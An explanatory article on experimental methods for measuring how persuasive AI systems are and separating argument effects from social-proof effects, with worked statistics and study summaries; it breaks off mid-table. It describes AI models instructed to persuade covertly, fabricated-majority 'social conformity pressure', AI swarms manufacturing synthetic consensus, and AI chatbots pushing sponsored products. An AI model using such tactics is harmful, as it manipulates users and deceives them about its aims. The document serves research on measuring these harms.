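# Measuring How Persuasive AI Systems Are, and Separating Their Effect from Social Proof

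## Persuasion, conformity and social proof

Researchers measure how persuasive an AI system is by having people read its messages or talk to it, then checking how much their opinions or behaviour have changed. But people also change their minds because others seem to agree with one another, and an AI system can create that impression. Several chatbots can take the same side, or one chatbot can say that most people hold a particular view. A study that records only the final change of opinion can't separate the effect of this apparent agreement from that of the system's own persuasiveness.

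In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) at the National University of Singapore had people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. Suppose someone in the three-chatbot group thinks self-driving cars belong on public roads. Three chatbots with names and cartoon faces disagree, one after another, and give their reasons. The person also learns that the three agree among themselves, which one participant wrote "made me feel like an outsider". If the person then rates self-driving cars lower than before, the objections may have been good, being alone on the other side may have been uncomfortable, or three voices may have seemed more likely to be right than one. Comparing the ratings from before and after cannot show which of these caused the change, and the person may not know either.

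### The vocabulary of experiments

One person's change of mind is ambiguous, so researchers compare groups. A *persuasive effect* is the difference in average opinion or behaviour between people exposed to a persuasion attempt and a comparison group. The *control condition* is whatever the comparison group experiences. The choice of control matters a good deal because it determines what the researcher subtracts.

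Noah Goldstein, Robert Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius tested hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels. One sign appealed to the environment, and the other added that almost 75% of guests took part. According to *Social proof*, a glossary entry from The Behavioral Scientist, guests reused towels 35.1% of the time with the first sign and 44.1% with the second. The difference is 9 percentage points, or a rise of about 26% relative to the first sign's rate, so it helps to check which of the two a study reports. The 9 points measure only the effect of adding the sentence about other guests, because both groups had read a request. To measure the effect of the request itself, the hotel would have needed some rooms with no sign.

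A comparison of this kind is only as good as the match between the groups. If the more easily swayed people all saw the second sign, it would seem more persuasive than it is. *Random assignment* addresses this by placing people in conditions by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in what the researchers do to them. Song and colleagues assigned their participants this way.

Random assignment cannot separate the effects of several things bundled into one treatment. A *confound* is something that varies together with the factor under study and could explain the result instead. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, studied 58 people who held a view on a local political issue. Some received written information contradicting that view, while others spent 30 to 45 minutes in a face-to-face group discussion. According to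 a summary of the study in Franzen and Mader (2023), *The power of social influence*, 8% of the first group and 38% of the second changed their opinion. The 30-point difference cannot be attributed to social pressure alone, because a discussion also lets people answer objections on the spot and probably holds their attention for longer than a sheet of paper does.

### Social proof and conformity

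*Social proof* means taking other people's apparent agreement or behaviour as a reason to agree or do likewise. The psychologist Robert Cialdini made it one of six principles in an account of how professional persuaders work. In Cialdini's deliberately naive wording, quoted by Farnam Street, the more people find an idea correct, "the more the idea will be correct". Cialdini holds that the effect is stronger when there are more of these people and when they are more like the person deciding. *The gentle science of persuasion, part three* (2007), an article from the W. P. Carey business school, where Cialdini held a professorship, illustrates both points with a 1982 study of door-to-door fundraising. Fundraisers showed residents a list of neighbours who had already given, and the longer the list, the more likely residents were to donate.

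Social proof can also undermine the message that carries it. Cialdini's example, again from Farnam Street, is a campaign against drugs or alcohol that cites high rates of abuse to raise concern. Some readers instead learn from the figure that many people drink, and gradually do the same. The argument and the social proof then have opposite effects, and a simple count of who changed their behaviour would measure only the net effect.

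*Conformity* is a shift in someone's answer toward the answer of a group, whatever the motive. Psychologists have studied it for most of a century, and the best-known experiments asked people to judge the lengths of lines.

### Asch's line experiments

In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists set out to show that opinions follow the crowd. They asked students for their preferences, later told them the supposed preferences of a large group or of experts, and asked again. Many students changed their answers, although nobody had offered them an argument. The social psychologist Solomon Asch was suspicious of how easily these experiments succeeded. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) wondered whether the students had changed their opinions or only given the answers they thought a good subject should give. He therefore chose a question whose answer people could see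 for themselves.

Seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and looked at two cards, one with a single line and one with three. They said aloud, in seat order, which of the three lines matched the single one. All but one were working for the experimenter. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer first. The others answered correctly in six of the 18 rounds to stay believable. In the other 12, the *critical trials*, they all named the same wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

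In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) reported that 36.8% of the answers from 123 subjects were wrong in the group's direction on critical trials, where the group gave a wrong answer. To find out how hard the task was without a group, Asch had 37 other students write down their answers privately. Their error rate was 0.7%, and 35 of the 37 made no mistakes, so the group's effect was about 36 percentage points. The 37 came from a different college, so students were not randomly assigned to face the group or answer alone. That is a flaw by present standards, but it can hardly account for a gap of this size. When the group answered correctly, the subjects who faced it made only three errors in 738 judgments, so poor eyesight does not explain their errors on the critical trials.

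Nearly two thirds of the answers on critical trials were correct, a fact that popular retellings tend to leave out. About a quarter of the subjects never gave in, while another quarter or so followed the group on eight or more of the 12 trials. All the subjects who yielded underestimated how often they had done it, so asking people afterwards whether a group swayed them is a weak substitute for a control condition.

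Asch then varied the number of opponents.

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

A single opponent had little effect, but the rate of conformity rose steeply as the number of opponents increased to three. It then levelled off, so fifteen opponents had no more effect than three or four.

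Unanimity turned out to matter more than size. When Asch gave the subject a single ally who answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their former level. The ally did not even have to be right. In one variation the dissenter always chose a line that was further off than the majority's choice, and errors still dropped to 9%. It seems that subjects could trust their own eyes once somebody had broken ranks, whether or not that person saw what they saw. (Language models may not share this trait. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, put 12 models through a version of the design, and a correct ally from the majority's own group made no clear difference.)

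The finding has held up reasonably well. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in Bern in 2021, with five actors per group, and got an error rate of 33%. They also cite an analysis of 44 close replications, in which the average error rate was 25%. In Bern, they randomly selected some subjects to earn a Swiss franc for every correct answer. Payment reduced the error rate by 8 percentage points, to 25%, so some of the conformity disappeared when wrong answers lost people money. Most of it remained, though a franc is a small incentive.

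### Agreement without arguments

Asch's design is useful for separating the two influences because the majority did so little. Asch told its members to announce their answers clearly but "not to take issue with the critical subject", and not to look directly at the subject or act surprised. No one explained why the second line was the right match, and no one could honestly have done so. The subjects learned only that the others agreed, so any influence on them did not come from an argument someone had given them.

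Political opinions, unlike judgments about lines on a card, can't be checked by looking, so Franzen and Mader also asked their subjects five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. Because these questions had no correct answers from which to count errors, they randomly varied whether the actors in a group answered yes or no. When the actors said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the real subjects said so too, compared with 29% when the actors said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points, although the actors again offered no arguments. The questions were moderate and fairly general, and the students may never have had firm views on them. They also answered aloud, so the gap shows the effect on what people say in front of others. How much of it they believed an hour later is unknown. Even so, a persuasion study that inadvertently included such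 a strong cue alongside its arguments could greatly overestimate the effect of the arguments.

Unlike Asch's experiments, most persuasion studies give people reasons, usually from one source, and compare them with people who received none. That is sensible enough when a single source speaks only for itself, but when several sources agree and also give reasons, the effects of the reasons and the agreement are hard to separate. Mallinson and Hatemi describe an early experiment on attitudes to divorce in which Kenneth Hardy placed one participant among six actors who gave their opinions and their reasons for them. This is closer to real life than calling out line numbers, but the results are harder to interpret because the participant encountered both influences at once. The person facing three chatbots is in the same situation as Hardy's participant.

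### Two reasons to follow a group

Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards, and those who had yielded gave different reasons. Some had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right". Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they felt they had to hide at all costs. A few had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results.

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) supplied the terms psychologists still use for two kinds of social influence. *Informational influence* is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". A subject who decides that eight people are probably more accurate than one is responding to it. *Normative influence* is the pressure to meet other people's expectations, either to be accepted or to avoid standing out. The two usually occur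 together, but either can occur without the other. A person can repeat the group's answer without believing it, or learn something from an opponent they have no wish to please.

BCcampus' *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming* explains that informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, a real change in what the person thinks. But someone who conformed only to avoid embarrassment has less reason to keep the new answer once the group has gone, which is why Deutsch and Gerard compared answers given face to face with answers given anonymously.

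Deutsch and Gerard considered a person who judges which of two lines is longer, then learns that a measuring instrument that has never been wrong gives the opposite answer. The person may well reconsider, but this could hardly count as normative influence, because people don't seek a measuring instrument's approval. The case is less clear for a chatbot with a name and a face. Some of Song and colleagues' participants felt left out by a group of such chatbots.

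Informational influence from several chatbots is reasonable only when their answers are independent. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and each judge has a 70% chance of being right. If one judge picks the first answer, the chance that it is correct is 70%. If three judges pick it independently, the chance is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. But if the three judges are copies of one model that always answer alike, the second and third add no information and the chance stays at 70%. A listener who treats the copies as independent would wrongly put the chance at 93%.

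Copies of a language model don't always write the same reply, because replies are generated partly by chance. Agreement among copies is therefore some evidence that the model answers consistently. It is much weaker evidence that the model is right, because every copy shares the errors the model learned in training. Song and colleagues similarly argue that when chatbots draw on one source of data, the number that give an opinion has no bearing on its accuracy. Asch had a similar worry about human groups, and wrote that consensus is productive only if "each individual contribute independently out of his experience and insight".

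So it matters which kind of influence moved the person in the opening case. If it was informational, the person mistakenly counted one model as three independent sources, and learning that the three chatbots were the same model ought to undo some of the change. If it was normative, learning this might help less, and a chance to answer in private might help more. A sound argument about the accident record of self-driving cars, by contrast, is as strong from one copy of a model as from five, so someone who changes their mind because of it has not double-counted any evidence.

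## Defining the effects to be separated

Before choosing a control condition, an evaluator has to decide what counts as the AI system's own persuasive effect. The *estimand* is the quantity that researchers set out to measure. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) urge researchers to state it precisely and independently of any statistical model.

The choice can change the answer a great deal. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's views on universal basic income. One openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued its case in other conversations moved them by 0.034. Either figure could describe how persuasive the chatbot is, depending on which setting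 the evaluator means.

Evaluators face a similar choice with a *majority signal*, meaning any cue that others hold a position, such as several agreeing speakers, visible votes or a cited poll. Social proof is a confound if the evaluator wants to measure the effect of the arguments and the signal merely came along with them. The same cue may instead be a mechanism, if the system persuades people partly by showing or claiming agreement.

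### When to subtract the majority signal

Suppose a team wants to measure how convincing a model's arguments are, but uses three chatbots to deliver them only because its software was built for group chats. The team should subtract the effect of the chatbots' agreement, because that agreement comes from the study's design and will be absent when people use the model in an ordinary chat window. Leaving the effect in would also distort comparisons between models, since a weak model presented through three chatbots might outscore a better one presented through a single chatbot.

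The reverse problem can also occur, when researchers want to measure social influence and need to subtract another effect. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) points out that tests of conformity in language models usually name a speaker and repeat an answer at the same time, so repetition is a third factor that can be mistaken for social influence.

When the AI itself appeals to the majority, however, the appeal is part of the system's persuasive skill, and an evaluator who subtracts its effect will underrate the system. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls this tactic "social conformity pressure". For example, a model might generate a warning that a user's friends would disapprove of a choice, or a claim about what most others do in the user's situation. Similarly, the list of generous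 neighbours that fundraisers showed to residents was part of their appeal, and the donations it prompted count towards what they raised.

An evaluator should still report the tactic's contribution separately. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information, and they class social conformity pressure as manipulative. They concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice, and an accurate, relevant poll is arguably evidence. But a developer would want to know whether a system persuades people with facts about the policy or with majorities it has made up, because made-up majorities call for a different remedy.

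Sometimes the apparent agreement is part of how an AI system is deployed. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep persistent identities and coordinate while varying their tone and content. Such accounts could create what the paper calls a "synthetic consensus" by seeding the same story in separate communities and liking one another's posts. An assessment of this threat should measure the combined effect of the messages and the apparent agreement, because the operation would use both.

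Even here, measuring the effects separately helps in choosing a defence. Rebutting the arguments should help if they cause most of the persuasion, but exposing the accounts as a single operation may help more if the apparent number of supporters does. Schroeder and colleagues note that rudimentary bots already simulate consensus by copying messages. To assess the language model rather than the whole operation, an evaluator would therefore need to compare accounts run by the model with an equal number of simple bots.

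Whether a social signal is accidental therefore depends on the research question as well as the apparatus. Song and colleagues' three chatbots would carry an accidental signal if the question were how persuasive one chatbot is, but they would represent a deployment if a company planned to put three agents in every chat. The total effect describes what happened to the participants in that set-up, but it cannot be used to predict the effect of a different number of speakers.

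### Four groups and five effects

Researchers can separate the effects by varying the persuasive content and the majority signal independently. Let Y(a, s) be the average outcome if everyone in the study were in condition (a, s), where a is 1 if the persuasive content is present and 0 if it is absent, and s is defined the same way for the majority signal. Each person has four potential outcomes, one for each condition, as in the framework of *Causal inference from treatment-control studies having an additional factor* (2022). Researchers observe only one of the four per person, but random assignment lets them estimate all four averages.

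Here is an invented example. People rate their support for a new tram line from 0 to 100. Some first chat about an unrelated topic, while others hear arguments for the line from one chatbot. A further group learns that three chatbots support the line but hears no reasons, much as Asch's subjects heard only which line the others had picked. The last group gets the same arguments as the second, along with the news that three chatbots agree. The average ratings afterwards are:

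| | No majority signal | Majority signal |
|---|---|---|
| **No arguments** | 50 | 54 |
| **Arguments** | 58 | 65 |

These four numbers yield five effects.

| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument effect | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 58 − 50 = 8 |
| Effect of the signal alone | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 54 − 50 = 4 |
| Social increment | Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) | 65 − 58 = 7 |
| Interaction | [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] − [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] | 7 − 4 = 3 |
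| Total effect | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 65 − 50 = 15 |

A study that compared only the first and last groups would find a change of 15 points. The arguments' effect without a signal is 8 points, so attributing all 15 to the arguments would overstate that effect by 88%.

The *argument effect* is the change caused by the persuasive content when no majority signal is present. The *social increment* is the further change caused by adding the signal to the same content. The two always add up to the total effect, so the social increment is the amount to subtract when the signal is present by accident. Subtracting the effect of the signal alone would leave 11 points, which is still too high, because in this example the signal has a larger effect on people who have also heard the arguments.

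That extra influence is the *interaction*, which appears only when both ingredients are present. An interaction can also be negative. When planning an experiment on how people judge campaign messages, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*) expected people to dislike both openly persuasive outreach and outreach by AI, but they saw reasons for two opposite predictions about the combination. A machine that tries to persuade might seem especially threatening, or people who already disliked a message for one feature might not think much worse of it for having the other.

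Similar predictions to both of these can be made about majority signals. Learning that others agree might lead people to take an argument more seriously. But people already persuaded by the argument have less reason to move again, and a rating of 95 cannot rise by 15 points. The combined effect of the argument and the majority signal may therefore differ from the sum of their separate effects.

"Main effect" often causes confusion here. It often means an average across the conditions of the other factor. In the example, the arguments add 8 points without the signal and 11 with it, so their main effect in this sense is 9.5, although no group in the study changed by that amount. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) explains that the number the software reports depends on how researchers code the conditions. In a regression with an interaction term, coding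 absent and present as 0 and 1 gives the effect without the signal, 8, while coding them as −0.5 and 0.5 gives the average, 9.5. A reader who wants the argument effect needs to check which of these a published figure represents.

### What separation costs

Detecting small effects requires large samples because people's opinions vary for many reasons unrelated to the experiment. If opinions have a standard deviation of σ and each group has n people, the variance of a group's average is σ²/n. The difference between two groups' averages has twice that variance. The square root of this doubled variance, the *standard error*, is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate.

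Researchers commonly test at the 5% level (two-sided), which means that an estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as statistically significant. They also commonly aim for 80% *power*, an 80% chance of passing this test if the effect is real. That requires a further margin of 0.84 standard errors, so the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors in size. Squaring this gives 7.85, and for a true effect of d points the number of people needed in each group is:

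n = 2 × 7.85 × σ² / d²

The interaction combines four averages, each with its own chance error, so its variance is 4σ²/n. The number needed in each of the four cells is:

n = 4 × 7.85 × σ² / d²

Suppose the standard deviation in the tram example is 25 points. The middle column below gives the resulting sample sizes.

| Effect | Size in points | People per group | With a prior opinion measure |
|---|---|---|---|
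| Total effect | 15 | 44 | 16 |
| Argument effect | 8 | 154 | 56 |
| Social increment | 7 | 201 | 73 |
| Signal alone | 4 | 614 | 221 |
| Interaction | 3 | about 2,180 | about 785 |

The bundled comparison needs by far the fewest participants, under 90 in total, which may be one reason researchers run it. Measuring the interaction requires about 8,700.

A study large enough to detect the argument effect will usually be far too small to detect the interaction. With 154 people in each of the four cells, the chance of detecting the 3-point interaction is only about 11%. An estimate would reach significance only if chance error inflated it considerably, and the significant positive estimates would average nearly 10 points, more than three times the true effect. Gelman similarly warns that an interaction half the size of the main effect needs 16 times the sample.

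Small samples also make it easy to wrongly conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not, a mistake the research-methods blog Data Colada describes as very common. With 201 people per cell, the tram study would have an 80% chance of detecting the signal's effect among people who heard the arguments, but only about a 36% chance among those who did not. The researchers could easily conclude that the signal works only alongside arguments, although in this example it works with or without them.

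Actual studies vary widely in size. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which 127 people, about 42 per condition, talked with three AI agents whose pattern of agreement varied by condition. By the formula above, groups of this size have 80% power to detect a difference of about 15 points on the tram scale, or about 9 with a good prior measure. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch recruited 1,800 people in each of two countries, or about 450 per cell. That would be enough to detect an interaction of between 6 and 7 points on this scale without a prior measure, but not one of 3 points.

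The right-hand column of the table shows how much asking for people's opinions beforehand helps. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of ρ, adjusting for the earlier one leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original variance. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so researchers need 36% as many people. The standard technique is *analysis of covariance*, and *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* (Borm, Fransen and Lemmens, 2007) explains how to calculate the sample size. For the interaction, the adjustment reduces the total from about 8,700 people to about 3,140. That is still a large sample, but well below the 76,977 participants in the three experiments of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025).

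People who have just stated an opinion may stick to it to look consistent. In *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston compare designs with and without repeated measurement in six studies and report a substantial gain in precision with little to no bias. This may not carry over to majority signals, since people who have already stated an opinion may be especially reluctant to be seen giving way. A team with the resources could check by leaving out the first question for a random part of the sample.

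Many evaluators don't need to estimate the interaction, so they can recruit far fewer people. Three groups are enough to estimate the argument effect and the social increment: one that sees neither the arguments nor the social signal, one that sees only the arguments, and one that sees both. In the tram example, this design takes about 600 people, or 220 with the prior measure. However, the evaluator can't tell whether the 7-point increment comes from the signal itself or from the signal making the arguments more convincing.

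### Asking people whether they felt pressure

Researchers could save even more by running only the bundled comparison and asking participants afterwards, "Did you feel pressure to agree?" They could then use the answers to estimate how much of the total effect came through feeling pressured. This is *mediation analysis*, and the feeling of pressure is the *mediator*, something that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. One standard method multiplies the treatment's effect on the mediator by the mediator's apparent effect on the outcome.

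This analysis can mislead because researchers randomly assign the treatment but not the feeling of pressure. In another invented study, the total effect is 15 points and pressure influences no one. Half the participants are easygoing, and they move 20 points on hearing the arguments and also report feeling pressure. The others move 10 points and report none. Those who report pressure move 10 points more than the rest, and they make up half of the treated group, so the analysis attributes 5 of the 15 points to pressure. The true figure is zero, because the easygoing participants' temperament explains both their reports of pressure and their larger shifts.

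To rule this out, researchers have to assume *sequential ignorability*. Roughly, the treatment must be as good as random, and so must the mediator among people with the same treatment and measured background. Random assignment guarantees the first condition, but *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) states that no experiment can enforce the second. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) adds that researchers cannot test the assumption directly, even in randomised experiments. Both papers recommend sensitivity analysis, which shows how far the conclusion would shift if the assumption failed by a given amount. This is sensible, but it gives a range of possible answers, whereas a randomised signal would give an estimate.

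A question about pressure has other weaknesses. It would miss almost all informational influence, because someone who takes three chatbots for three independent judges may follow them without feeling any pressure. Answers given after people change their minds may also be a result of that change. Asch's subjects underestimated how often they had yielded, and people who have been persuaded might similarly exaggerate the merits of whoever persuaded them.

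Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran into this last problem in an experiment on charitable giving, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI raised more money than professional canvassers. The researchers asked people 14 questions covering seven ways their conversation partner might have persuaded them, and people rated the AI higher on all 14. The researchers suggest that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, in which case they are weak evidence of what convinced people.

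A separate experiment by the same team was more useful because it randomly assigned some people to an AI that wrote at roughly the speed and length of a human debater. The unrestricted AI led coached elite debaters by 4.1 points, while the restricted AI had no lead. Because the assignment was random, temperament cannot explain the drop. But the restriction changed speed, length and the number of factual claims together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most.

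Randomising the majority signal has a similar limit, because it measures the cue's total effect without showing whether people felt pressed to agree or took the agreement as evidence. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (Bullock, Green and Ha, 2010) cautions that even experiments cannot remove every threat to conclusions about mediators. An evaluator who only wants to know how much to subtract doesn't need to identify the route, because the social increment includes the effects of all routes.

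## Choosing a control condition for a conversation with one AI

The argument effect is the gap between people who hear arguments and people who hear none. The second group could do nothing, watch an unrelated film, chat with the same AI about holidays, or read a leaflet on the subject, and this choice can change the result severalfold. In one experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, people who talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o ended up 8.8 points closer to the position it argued for, on a 100-point scale, than people who had no persuasive conversation, but only 2.9 points closer than people who had read a short persuasive message by the same model.

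A study participant who discusses a tram line with a chatbot for ten minutes reads a case for building the line, but also answers the same question twice, spends time on a task, uses a chatbot and thinks about trams. They may also guess what the researchers hope to find. The argument effect should include only the effect of reading that case, so a good control group shares as many of the other experiences as possible.

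| What the comparison group does | What the comparison removes | What it leaves in, besides the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Answers twice with nothing in between | Drift in people's answers, news events | Time and effort, using a chatbot, thinking about the topic, guessing the study's purpose |
| Looks at a blank page or an unrelated text or video | Drift, time spent | Using a chatbot, thinking about the topic, guessing the purpose |
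| Chats with the same AI about something else | Drift, time, using a chatbot | Thinking about the topic, guessing the purpose |
| Reads a text on the topic | Drift, thinking about the topic, any arguments the text shares with the AI | The back-and-forth, extra time and material |
| Reads an argument against an indisputable fact | Careless answering | Thinking about the topic, most of the guessing |
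| Uses an ordinary search tool | What people would have done without the AI | Everything that differs between a chat and a search page |
| Talks to an AI that argues the opposite | Drift, time, using a chatbot, thinking about the topic | The opposing AI's own effect, guessing in both directions |

### Doing nothing, or something unrelated

Without a control group, ordinary inconsistency in people's answers can look like persuasion. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), people discussed policy proposals with an AI and rated the proposals before and after. On questions about US politics, individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, counting moves in either direction.

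Some of that movement would have happened anyway, because people rarely pick exactly the same point on a scale twice. Suppose each answer varies around the person's real opinion, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s. The average distance between two answers is then 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. If s were 0.83 points, the average movement would be 0.94 even if the conversation had persuaded nobody.

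A control group that answers the questions twice, with nothing in between, would show how much answers change on their own, as well as the effect of any news that broke during the study. But this group is a poor match for people who have just spent ten minutes typing, who may be tired, bored or in a better mood than before. Showing the control group a blank page or an unrelated video for the same amount of time matches the time spent, though only the other group will have just used a chatbot.

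Published descriptions of control groups can be misleading about whether participants talked to an AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* defines its control as a group with "no persuasive conversation", but nearly all of these people did talk to an AI. The exceptions were in the first of the three studies, where about a fifth of the control group read an unrelated message instead.

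### Talking to the same AI about something else

In these three studies, adults in the UK rated a political proposal on three 100-point scales and wrote a few lines explaining their view. Most then talked for two to ten turns with one of 19 language models. The researchers had told the model to persuade the person of a set position on one of 707 issues, and not to reveal this aim. The control group instead chatted about a harmless subject such as dogs, paper books or iPhones. Everyone then rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the two groups' average ratings, adjusting for the earlier ones.

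An off-topic chat of this kind takes about as much effort as a persuasive one and involves the same sort of machine, but it doesn't make people think about the proposal. The written explanation narrows that gap, since both groups had to think about the issue somewhat before they started, though writing an explanation probably prompts less reflection than several minutes of debate.

In the third study, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points relative to the control group. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 points, Grok-3 by 9.1, and an older GPT-4o by 8.6. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are more useful for thinking about controls than for judging current systems. All four figures use the same control group of roughly a thousand people. If that group's average happened to be a point too low, every model would look a point more persuasive than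 it was, but their ranking wouldn't change.

A control group without a chatbot would have been a serious mistake for Hewitt and colleagues, because 34 of their 65 proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, such as which sources they should cite. Ten minutes with a chatbot could change someone's opinion on that, whatever the conversation was about. So the control group, a quarter of the 4,088 American participants, talked to the AI about travel.

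Their AI models acted as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade. The researchers wanted to know whether opinions would move in the same direction as in *deliberative polls*, events at which a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and talks in small groups. On questions where opinion had shifted in the polls, it tended to shift the same way after a discussion with an AI (p = 0.02 for US politics and p = 0.01 for chatbots). There was no clear sign of this pattern after the travel chats (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

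Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the issue caused the pattern. They are probably right, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares a significant result with a non-significant one, the mistake that Data Colada warns about. For each of the 12 topics, about 85 people talked about travel and about 255 discussed the issue, so the travel group's averages have three times the variance. A correlation of the same strength would have been harder to detect in that group. Testing the difference between the two correlations would have been more convincing.

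The travel group also helped in judging whether talking to an AI polarises people. After participants discussed an issue with an AI, their answers were more spread out than before, with a statistically significant increase in standard deviation of about 0.1 points. But the difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07), so the evidence for polarisation is much weaker than it would seem from the before-and-after figures alone.

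*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) also used a neutral chat as the control. People described a conspiracy theory they believed, then GPT-4 Turbo either argued against it or talked with them about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% on average among people whose theory the AI argued against, and the drop was still there two months later. The neutral chat rules out the possibility that just talking to a friendly AI reduces conspiracy beliefs. On its own, it cannot show whether people needed the AI's particular rebuttals or whether any long discussion of the theory would have reduced their belief.

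The subject of the neutral chat could also affect opinions. One proposal in *DeliberationBench* was about biofuels for industries such as aviation, and someone who has just planned a flight in a neutral chat about travel may see that proposal differently. Porter and Velez (2022) argue in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments* that researchers seldom know which side effects a placebo is supposed to cancel, and should therefore average over many placebos. The UK studies do this on a small scale by using eight off-topic subjects. If one of them shifted opinions on some issue by 2 points, the control group's average on that issue would move by only a quarter of a point.

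### Reading instead of talking

If the comparison group reads a persuasive text on the same issue, the study measures what conversation adds to written argument, which is useful to know but isn't the persuasive effect of the AI.

In the UK studies, some people read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions by 2.94 points more than reading its message, and talking to GPT-4.5 moved them by 3.60 points more. These differences exclude the effect of the messages themselves, which moved opinions by 6.1 and 6.9 points relative to the control group, so on their own they make the models look less persuasive than they were.

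The back-and-forth doesn't fully explain the remaining 3 or so points either. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words, so the AI could make many more claims. To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers would need to give people who only read as much material as people who talk with the AI, for instance by showing them the transcript of someone else's conversation.

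The researchers contacted participants from the first study again after a month. The choice of comparison matters even more for these follow-up results. The table gives the effects in points relative to the control group.

| | Immediately afterwards | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.80 | 3.17 |
| Message by GPT-4o | 6.05 | 3.00 |

Measured against the control group, 36% of the conversation's effect lasted, as did 42% in a second round of conversations in the same study. But the advantage of conversation over reading the message almost disappeared. It shrank by 2.84 points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 5.21), to a best estimate of about 0.1 points. The interval is wide because few people had read the message, so a lasting advantage of a point or two remains possible. An evaluator could reasonably report that the AI's influence lasts or that conversation has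 no lasting advantage, depending on whether the baseline was the control group or the people who read the message.

Another option is a neutral briefing, which would get people thinking about the issue and give them the basic facts without arguing for a side. The remaining difference between the conditions would then be closer to the effect of one-sided argument. However, it would be difficult to write 707 briefings that everyone accepts as neutral.

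### Arguing against a fact

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, a 2024 study by the AI company Anthropic, tested arguments on subjects where few people have firm views, such as rules for AI companions or the ethics of exploring space. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in favour of it, and rated their support again. The arguments came from five of the company's models and from human writers who were not professional persuaders. Claude 3 Opus, then the company's strongest model, was about as persuasive as the human writers.

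As a control, the researchers showed people arguments Claude 2 had written against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water. Opinions hardly changed, which the researchers took as a sign that inattention and random answering were not inflating their results.

This is a fair test of inattention. Most people presumably start near the top of the scale on the freezing point of water, so careless second answers would mostly be lower, and the average would drop as if the argument had worked. The average did not change, which suggests most people were paying attention.

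This control is a much weaker test of whether people changed their ratings to please the researchers. A participant who wants to help can raise a rating for regulating AI companions from 4 to 5 without embarrassment, but would feel foolish expressing doubt about the temperature at which water freezes. Anthropic acknowledges that some participants may have felt they ought to report a change. It also notes a possible bias in the other direction, because people tend to stay close to a rating they have just given.

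The comparison between Claude and the human writers is more reliable. If people exaggerate their shifts by the same amount whoever wrote the argument, the exaggeration cancels when researchers subtract one author's score from another's. A study with a poor control condition can therefore still rank persuaders correctly, even if it badly misestimates how much each one persuades.

### A search engine and a real choice

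Sometimes the most useful control is whatever people would otherwise have used. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. Most of them did not know that the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Some people used a search engine that put the sponsored books at the top of each page. Others talked to one of five AI models, which either listed the sponsored books first with neutral descriptions or tried to sell them.

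| Condition | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
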